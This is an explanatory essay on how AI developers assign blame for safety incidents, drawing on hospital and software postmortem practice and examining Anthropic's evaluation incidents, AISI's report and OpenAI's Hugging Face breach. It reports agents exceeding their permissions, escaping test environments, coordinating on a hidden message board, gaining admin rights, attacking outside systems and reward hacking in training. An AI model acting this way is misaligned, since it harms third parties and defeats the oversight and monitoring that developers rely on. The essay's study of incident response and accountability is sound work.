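# Assigning blame for safety incidents at AI developers: individuals, organisations and the reporting of near misses

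## Incidents, near misses and the meanings of blame

When an AI system does something its developer meant to prevent, someone has to decide who was at fault. It could be the engineer who set up the test, the board that approved the release schedule, or anyone in between, and some serious people argue that it was nobody in particular. Most organisations have an attribution style, a habit of looking either for the person who made the mistake or for the process that allowed it. Hospitals have argued over this choice for about three decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them and from aviation. AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, had to face it in public in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within ten days of each other that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

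### What counts as an incident

An incident occurs when an AI system, or the process that tests or contains it, fails in a way that causes harm or breaks a safety boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one in which a version of Claude, the company's AI model, took login credentials and reached a database belonging to a real company during what was supposed to be a fictional hacking exercise.

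A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or timely correction. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, describes one. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it.

A containment failure happens when an AI system acts outside the environment or permissions its developer set for it. For example, Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test machines that Anthropic believed were offline.

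An evaluation failure happens when a test of a model gives a wrong or misleading result, or when nobody acts on a correct warning from testing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an example of the first kind, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but the updated model flattered users excessively. OpenAI's 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, is an example of the second kind. Before the breach, the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

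These categories overlap. AISI's agents went well beyond the scope of the test, which makes the event a containment failure in the sense of permissions. AISI does not call it an escape, because it had given the agents internet access on purpose and none of them tried to break out of the isolated machines they ran on. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no permitted solution, which is an evaluation failure. AISI found no resulting harm, so the attempt on the software project was also a near miss.

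Lawmakers mostly define AI incidents as events that cause actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many regulators borrow, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and calls an event that plausibly could a "hazard". The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, but does not cover near misses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's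 definition.

So a developer can have a near miss that none of these laws requires it to report. Mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases and investigate the worst. For now, what anyone learns from a near miss depends heavily on whether the people who saw it speak up. How a developer assigns blame matters in practice mainly because people who expect punishment may keep quiet. How often they do is a disputed empirical question.

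Incident counts also depend on how an organisation groups events and how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic reported three incidents arising from six test runs, while AISI reported one incident made up of 19 separate actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company's first search had missed. Such totals are therefore not a sound basis for comparing two organisations' safety.

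### The people in the chain

Seven roles come up repeatedly. A researcher picks the model, writes or selects the prompt, and starts the run. An infrastructure engineer builds the machines it runs on and sets the rules for what those machines can reach. An on-call responder receives the alerts, sometimes at night, and decides whether to stop everything. A team lead decides who works on what and how much checking a run needs before it starts. An executive sets budgets and release dates. The board appoints the executive and is supposed to oversee the risks the company takes. An outside contractor may have built the test.

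The Anthropic incidents involved much of this chain. All four occurred in evaluations built by one partner, Irregular. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic describes as a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed until late July. Anthropic lists steps that might have caught the problem earlier: checking every internet path before the tests began, watching the logs live, and reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Each step was, or should have been, someone's job. In its post, Anthropic names Irregular but no employee of either company.

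People also blame the model. In its July account, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to behave as its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as a failure of operational security plus two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The shift matters for blame because nobody can discipline a model the way an employer disciplines a person. Blaming the model in practice means blaming whoever trained it or chose to run it, or blaming no one.

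### Five things that "blame" runs together

Suppose an engineer copies a network setting from an old test into a new one. The setting leaves a route to the internet open, and an agent gets out through it. Whether the engineer is to blame depends on which of five meanings of "blame" we use.

Blaming her can mean saying that she caused the event. She did, but so did the colleague who wrote the old setting, the lead who dropped the pre-run check and the contractor whose instructions were unclear. When an event has many causes, showing that someone was one of them does very little to settle whether they were at fault.

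It can mean that she deserves moral criticism, which depends on what she knew and what she could reasonably have done. If the old setting was labelled "no internet access", she caused the escape but does not deserve criticism for it. If she had seen the open route and decided not to bother closing it, she does deserve criticism.

It can mean that she has to give an account of what happened and what will change. This duty tends to come with the role, so the team lead may owe the explanation without ever having touched the setting. Reporting laws place a similar duty on the company. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident, whoever was at fault.

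Blame can mean discipline, such as a warning, a lost promotion or dismissal. The employer decides on the discipline and can get it wrong, either by firing someone who was not blameworthy or by promoting someone who was.

Blame can also mean legal liability, which courts and regulators decide and which may fall on the company even if no single employee did wrong. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that the incidents raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

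People often disagree about blame because they are using different items from this list. A manager who promises "no blame" may mean no discipline, while an injured outsider hears that no one will have to explain. Anthropic said that many factors contributed, and that in keeping with a blameless postmortem culture it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A blameless review rules out punishment in advance so that people will say what they did and knew. With the words "as if", Anthropic takes on the explanation and the repairs while leaving causation shared with Irregular, and it neither accepts nor denies moral fault or liability.

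### The person approach and the system approach

The standard framing comes from the British psychologist James Reason, whose *BMJ* article for doctors, *Human error* (2000), describes two ways to explain an error. The person approach attributes it to the forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness of the individual nearest the event. Its remedies are also aimed at the individual: discipline, retraining, the threat of a lawsuit, another written procedure, naming and shaming. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes even in the best organisations. Investigators who use it ask why the defences failed and try to change the conditions in which people work.

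Reason divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, such as slips, lapses, mistakes and broken rules, and they do their damage at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by earlier decisions on design, staffing or deadlines, and they can lie dormant for years until something else goes wrong. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm occurs only when holes in many slices happen to line up.

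Suppose a hospital nurse gives a patient the wrong drug after skipping the step of checking the label against the chart. This is the active failure. The ward was two nurses short, and the pharmacy stocked two drugs in nearly identical boxes. These latent conditions will remain after the hospital has dismissed the nurse. Real cases show the same mixture. *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* examined 37 medication events at one hospital, some of which began with staff skipping a check. It found poor decisions by front-line staff and faults in organisational processes at rates of about 48 per cent each.

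The AISI case contains a textbook example of a latent condition. The institute had weighed the risk of giving agents open internet access and judged it acceptable for the models of the time. Models improved, and AISI says it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. A sound decision can become outdated in this way, and Reason recognised that the decisions that create latent conditions are not necessarily mistaken.

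Reason granted that the person approach, which blames individuals for errors, is emotionally satisfying and often legally convenient, and that people do choose between safe and unsafe behaviour. The approach also suits managers, who would rather separate an employee's error from the institution's responsibility. But he argued that it loses information. Errors fall into recurrent patterns, the best people often make the worst mistakes, and an organisation that stops at the individual never finds the conditions that will lead the next person into the same error. He cited aviation maintenance, where some 90 per cent of quality lapses were judged blameless. That figure depends on somebody's judgement in a different industry, and a stricter judge would have produced a lower one. Reason still saw a place for blame. He thought staff would report errors only if they trusted the organisation, and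 that this trust needed a just culture, with a shared understanding of where blameless conduct ends and blameworthy conduct begins.

The system approach is now the standard view in patient safety. AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, presents it as the alternative to punishment and credits Reason with showing that isolated individual errors almost never cause catastrophic failures. But the evidence for it can be circular. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and so the results. In the domino model of the 1930s, four of the five dominoes concern the person, so an investigator who uses it will find people at fault. The Taiwan researchers found organisational causes using a checklist with a whole level for them. They may well have been right, but the checklist's design makes the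 near-equal percentages weaker evidence than they look.

Two further complications arise at AI developers. First, the last act before the harm is usually the model's. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's own errors of observation, understanding and decision as the causes closest to an incident, with training, design and circumstances behind them. The model is in the nurse's position, and most human contributions come at least one step earlier, where they look more like latent conditions than active failures. Second, people create latent conditions, which is also true in hospitals but matters more at AI developers. Reason himself attributes these conditions to designers, procedure writers and top management, so tracing the causes back may move the blame to someone more senior without removing it.

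### Biases and incentives

People who judge an incident afterwards know how it ended, and this can bias their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Experimenters test for outcome bias by presenting people with the same decision but different outcomes.

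The 2026 cases show how easily blame could come to depend on the damage done. In both Anthropic's tests and AISI's, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in public software. In Anthropic's case, the code stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In AISI's, the maintainer rejected the code. Yet AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, as was common practice, while Anthropic had left it open by accident. Someone who ranked the two teams by damage done would blame Anthropic more for its accident than AISI for its deliberate decision.

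Organisational incentives are the rewards and pressures that push staff toward some choices regardless of anyone's intentions. Four matter most at an AI developer. Release dates matter because safety tests come before a launch, so pausing a test to check something can delay the product. Promotion criteria matter if they reward shipping models but not preventing accidents. Pay tied to company value, usually through shares or options, gives employees a personal stake in good news. Competition can lead a developer to set its timetable in response to a rival's launch. None of this shows that incentives caused any particular incident. Neither Anthropic's July account nor AISI's lists a deadline among the causes, which could mean that deadlines played no part or that nobody looked for them.

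People who accept nearly all of the above still disagree about what a developer should do the morning after. There are five main positions:

- Blame no individual: rule out punishment, find out what happened and fix the conditions.
- Sort conduct with a culpability test, a fixed series of questions that separates honest mistakes from recklessness.
- Hold individuals answerable for the choices that were theirs to make.
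- Blame those who set the incentives, meaning the executives and boards behind the goals, deadlines and rewards.
- Repair the harm: ask who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it, and support the staff involved.

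## The warnings before the 2026 Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is a good test of these five positions because staff noticed parts of the problem three times beforehand, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and entered Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

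Nearly everything outsiders know about the human decisions comes from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August: a technical report and a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another outside research group. It covers the agents and contains very little about the staff.

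The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR estimates that the research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

### May: an unsolvable task and a first sighting

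On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on online files in an environment with no internet access. The agent spent a long time trying to get around the block and failed, but it left a stray file on an internal service that many agents shared. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board.

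The human decisions at this stage were ordinary. Someone set up a task without making sure that an agent could reach the materials, and someone gave the agents shared credentials for the service, which let them leave each other messages without breaking into anything. OpenAI names neither person, and its account contains no sign that anyone knew about the notes yet. The company also says that, at the scale of its training runs, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every problem is solvable. The task of 8 May looks like a latent condition in Reason's sense.

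The first people known to have seen something wrong were an internal team in late May. They saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were supposed to have no access. OpenAI's technical report covers this in one sentence, without identifying the team or explaining how its members interpreted what they saw, whom they told, or what they did next.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that on several occasions, including this one, a team saw the messages and decided not to interfere, halt work or pass the information up the chain. "Decided" implies that the team understood what it had seen and weighed what to do. The outcome is consistent with that, but OpenAI's account does not establish it. The team may have taken the messages for a harmless quirk, or it may have reported them to someone who did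 nothing, in which case the failing would be mostly that person's.

### 27 June: the advice not to stop

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. The next day a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the service as an improvised message board and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

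This decision looks the worst in hindsight, because the responders had a largely correct diagnosis, but it is easier to understand from the position of the person on call. ExploitGym tests hacking, so signs of hacking may have seemed like evidence that the test was working. A security responder who was checking for an intruder and found that the activity came from the company's own experiment might well have closed the case. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, though it does write that agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories.

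OpenAI's August account omits several facts that would settle how much blame the advice deserves: whether the responders knew that agents had held administrator rights since the day before, whether they had heard about the sighting in May, and who received the advice. On-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else made the decision, and a culpability test would have to start by establishing who. The agents kept and used their control of the service for another week.

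### 4 to 7 July: the outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the service and it went down. On 5 July monitoring systems raised an alert, and this time the responders found clear signs that the agents had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after the opening time listed for the security incident in OpenAI's table of events. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker.

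OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". At least two groups of staff, the team in May and the responders of 27 June, had already seen the board. "Not apparent" could mean that nobody told the leaders about it, or that somebody did and they didn't understand why it mattered.

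OpenAI's public accounts do not fully agree on how the message board was cleared. In early August, OpenAI staff described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covered the talk, reported that OpenAI cleared the board and patched the flaw, which sounds deliberate. In its later blog post, OpenAI describes the clearing as a side effect of the rebuild. The later account fits better with leaders who did not know that the board existed. The difference matters for judging them, because restarting the tests without knowing about the board is a lesser fault than restarting them after deliberately wiping it.

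Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about and, according to Axios, believed that it had fixed the problem. But the research model had been trained while the message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding a service does not remove habits that a model has already learned. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

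OpenAI's August documents do not identify who approved the restart or what that person checked first. It was probably one of the leaders who did not know about the board, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the decision looked reasonable but was based on bad information, and the harder question is why the leaders had not learned about the board in the six weeks since late May.

### 16 to 21 July: detection and disclosure

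Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did, and the attack ended partly by luck. METR found that many of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July but could not establish why. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the investigators thought OpenAI had probably shut those runs down without realising what the agents were doing.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

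An attack on its own systems finally alerted OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity, which staff later linked to ExploitGym. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack on its own systems. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who built a timeline from the Black Hat talk, writes that OpenAI discovered through this exchange that it was the attacker.

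OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and went public on 21 July, about two days after the alert. The company handled this disclosure better than the rest of the incident. OpenAI took longer to switch everything off, stopping all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then finding and shutting down one more version from the same family four days later.

### The conditions behind the decisions

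Several earlier choices made these events more likely. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag trouble. They covered many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations. It also left out the safeguards included in customers' versions of the models, in order to measure the models' full ability.

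OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors with hindsight about this incident. Kahn is sceptical because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the outside investigators, found that AI analysis of the agents' logs often missed key details or was wrong. A page also helps only if the person who answers it stops the run, and the run continued after an alert reached staff on 27 June.

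Another warning sign was that, before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI presents the figure of 198 as a finding of its investigation, so it is unclear whether anyone had counted the unsolved tasks before July. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, but METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be beaten by the intended route. Since that is more than 22 per cent, either the estimate is too high or models had already been getting right answers by unintended means. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board.

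Training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool to do it. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that such probing had increased as the run went on. OpenAI writes in its blog post that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The company says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has observed.

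Weekend staffing may also have mattered. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, the outage began the following Saturday, which was Independence Day, and the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday. This could be a coincidence, and OpenAI's August account does not discuss staffing. But anyone applying the system approach would want to know how many people were on duty and how senior they were.

### How OpenAI explained it

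OpenAI's explanation changed over the summer. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event a "security incident during model evaluation" and promised a review overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it kept updating into September, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and later came to see it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

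The technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. All three concern the test or the models, and the report discusses the staff's response more briefly. OpenAI writes in the report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas its blog post of the same date, 26 August, says that they "should have".

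The first wording means only that things might have gone differently, while the second means that the response fell below a standard. The blog post is also blunter in other ways. Its list of contributing causes includes weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings, and it states that the incident should never have happened. But both versions describe "signals" that could or should have triggered something, and neither identifies a person or team whose job it was to act.

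The difference is a single verb, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. It could simply reflect different drafters, or it could reflect legal caution. Outside lawyers helped run the response, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that same week, while other states had asked it to preserve documents.

Both documents appeal to hindsight. This is a fair defence of the team in May, who may have had no way of knowing what a few messages would lead to. It is weaker for 27 June, because the responders found the message board and the movement through the network at the time, even if the board's importance is more obvious in hindsight.

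### New rules for staff

Most of OpenAI's remedies are technical, but a few change what employees must do. The company is writing a list of escalation triggers, which are behaviours that staff must report upwards. Each is graded by severity, and each grade has a set response. The triggers include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, roughly what the team saw in May. OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must join a response and to "clarify decision rights", meaning who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The word "clarify" suggests that some of this was unclear in June and July. If so, whoever left it unclear is partly responsible for the advice of 27 June.

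OpenAI now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

This rule reverses the default that applied in June, when a run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. A run with a severe alert now stops unless someone can show that the alert is mistaken. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, the responders would have had to pause ExploitGym under this rule, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how alerts are graded, and OpenAI was still developing the grading in August. The rule also makes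 responders' conduct easier to judge later, since it is easier to establish whether someone paused a run within half an hour than whether they showed good judgement. OpenAI does not say in either August document what would happen to a responder who broke the rule, or whether it would protect one who halted an expensive run unnecessarily.

OpenAI also said in August that it was still examining the operating practices behind its early responses. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Its guidelines cover operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. In November the company introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.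 Later that month it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which has a section on incident response and disclosure. Monitoring now covers all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

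A fast off switch would have helped on 19 July, when hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, but not on 27 June, when staff advised against stopping.

### What outsiders could not check

Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's technical report contains no employee's reasoning. The report describes the advice of 27 June and the restart, but not the thinking behind either. Forlini notes that it also omits the wording of the prompt that researchers gave the agents. Anyone judging the employees involved has to guess what they knew and intended.

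The outside inquiry could not fill this gap. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the sighting in May and the detection on 19 July. They had seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. None concerned a decision by an employee, and the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and the data. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were all out of scope.

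OpenAI was only partly responsible for this focus. Six of the seven questions closely resemble ones METR had proposed in July for investigating this kind of incident, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The company also extended the inquiry, which it had first planned as a two-day visit, and supplied much fuller data during the later visits.

The findings about the agents have limits too. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They estimate that they saw a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Kahn asks why OpenAI failed to preserve the rest, while METR attributes the gaps partly to automatic resets of the machines the agents ran on. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from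 the investigators' report except the general terms of the inquiry, though METR says it flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

More important for assigning blame, METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. So readers have only OpenAI's word for the order of the decisions its staff made from May to July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders at all, but object that a company with so much at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

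METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also worried that its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. It acknowledges that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. The concern that blame keeps people quiet therefore applies to companies as well as to their staff.

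## The case for blaming no individual

People who would blame no individual argue that whoever made the mistake usually knows the most about it, and may keep quiet if talking could get them fired. A blameless review gives up punishment in advance in exchange for a full account. Its defenders think this is worthwhile even when the person was a bit careless, because the organisation can use the account to prevent the next incident, whereas punishment would be of little use to it.

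### From hospitals to software

The argument entered mainstream medicine in 1994, when Lucian Leape, a surgeon who had moved into health policy at Harvard, published "Error in Medicine" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Leape wrote that doctors and nurses learn to expect perfection of themselves, so hospitals treated errors as personal failings and responded with blame and more training. He contrasted this with aviation, where designers assume that pilots will make mistakes and try to keep them from causing crashes. Five years later the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, took the same view in *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and it mostly faulted badly designed systems. It held that people should still answer for their actions, including carelessness, but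 argued that blaming one person does little to stop the next from making the same error.

Software engineers adopted the idea later. John Allspaw, then head of technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for it in a 2012 essay, reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He cites the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel rather than Leape, so software engineers seem to have taken the idea more from the research that medicine also used than from medicine itself.

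Allspaw describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes or shames an engineer who contributed to a failure. Engineers then trust management less and stop volunteering details. As a result, managers know less about how people really work, latent conditions stay hidden, and errors become more likely. He writes that failing to understand an accident "all but guarantees that it will repeat", if not with the same engineer then with another.

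He also argues that the action must have made sense to the engineer at the time, or she would not have taken it. The useful question is why it made sense. "The screen said the tests had passed" identifies something to repair, but "she should have been more careful" does not. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book *Site Reliability Engineering*, makes a similar point: "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes".

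Allspaw answers "No. Well, maybe" to the question of whether this lets everyone off the hook. Engineers at Etsy are not punished, but they have to explain what they did and help to prevent a repeat. He therefore drops blame in the sense of discipline but keeps it in the sense of a duty to give an account.

The argument's weak point is its evidence. The cycle depends on fear keeping people quiet, which is plausible but disputed. Google says "with confidence" that its reviews have led to fewer outages, but the chapter contains no figures to compare. *Postmortem Culture*, Google's chapter of the same name in the companion workbook, gives a more concrete example. When engineers repeated a command meant to retire one rack of machines, a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Google credits the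 repairs from the review with making a similar incident three years later much smaller, which is encouraging, though the review did not prevent a recurrence.

### How a review works

An organisation first decides what will trigger a review. Deciding this before an incident makes it harder for a manager to skip an embarrassing review. Google's triggers include any loss of data, an outage above a set threshold, an intervention by an on-call engineer, and a failure of monitoring. Anyone with a stake in the event can also request a review. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* says the company reviews significant events whose outcome surprised its staff. This test is vaguer than Google's, but it may pick up more near misses, since an event can surprise people without breaking anything.

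The participants then build a timeline together. Each person describes what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. A facilitator runs the meeting, and its success depends largely on that person's skill.

Etsy (2016) gives an example adapted from real notes, in a post introducing its guide for facilitators. An engineer called Phil, who had caused a nine-minute outage, apologised and said he supposed he hadn't been paying attention. The group was ready to write "engineer error" and leave, but the facilitator asked Phil to go through what he had done. Two colleagues had approved his change. He had waited for the automatic tests and opened the results page, which he read as showing zero failures. A colleague, Lisa, said it showed eight. The page used a small italic font with slashed zeros, and when the facilitator asked who else had first read the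 number as a zero, most people raised their hands.

Without the extra questions, Phil's apology would have ended the inquiry and the font would have stayed the same. The show of hands is also a substitution test, which checks whether a comparable colleague might have done the same, but it is a rough one. People raised their hands in front of an embarrassed colleague, after hearing what he had seen. Lisa, moreover, had read the number correctly.

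Next the group looks for contributing conditions. In another Etsy review, the facilitator asked each engineer to draw how they thought the system worked. The drawings differed, and together they gave a fuller picture than any one engineer had. Google has senior engineers check whether a draft goes deep enough into the causes.

The two companies disagree about what a review is for. Etsy puts learning first and warns that looking for fixes encourages people to settle on a convenient "root cause". Google's workbook calls a review with no resulting actions "ineffective". Each action should have an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a verifiable end state, such as a new alert that fires when a set share of machines goes offline. The workbook's example of a bad action is to make humans "less error-prone". For an AI developer with an open route to the internet, Google's approach is probably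 safer in the first week, as long as the inquiry continues after the first fix.

Finally, the organisation publishes the review, at least internally. Google recommends publishing it quickly and sharing it as widely as possible, perhaps even with customers. Google also rewards candour. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. He received two small cash bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of staff, including Google's founders.

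### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 Anthropic applied this approach to an embarrassing mistake of its own. It released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that included the tool's source code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company seems to have uploaded all the original code to a public software platform instead of only the finished version. People published the files and no AI system acted outside its permissions, so this was a release error and not a containment failure. The leak did not expose the model itself, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data.

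Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said publicly that the leak happened because releasing the tool involved a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly", as quoted in NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering*. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes him as writing that "it's never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra [infrastructure]". Anthropic did not dismiss anyone. According to Lean Blog, a site about management and process improvement, Cherny said that the person involved still had the company's full trust and had fallen into a trap that could have caught anyone.

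An Anthropic spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error". This is compatible with Cherny's statement, because a person can cause a leak by mistake without being at fault. Fault is a moral judgement, which is hard to justify if the job depends on people performing the same manual step correctly every time.

The spokesperson's statement and Cherny's account differ in emphasis. Lean Blog argues that "human error" is only a description, because it leaves open why the error was possible. A reader who saw only the spokesperson's statement might picture one clumsy employee and a sound release process, which is nearly the opposite of what Cherny described.

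Cherny's "never" is also too strong. One leak can't establish that no individual is ever at fault, and the claim would excuse even an employee who published the code on purpose. It works better as a promise about how his team will treat mistakes than as a statement of fact. Google's reviews have a similar problem because they assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption helps people to talk, but it makes a review less likely to discover bad intentions or poor decisions.

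Whether the assumption was true in this case depends on whether someone bypassed the normal release safeguards, which is disputed. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought someone had, but Anthropic denied it. If Paz is right, the employee may have made a questionable choice. If Anthropic is right, the leak passed through every safeguard the company had, which shifts blame from the employee to the process.

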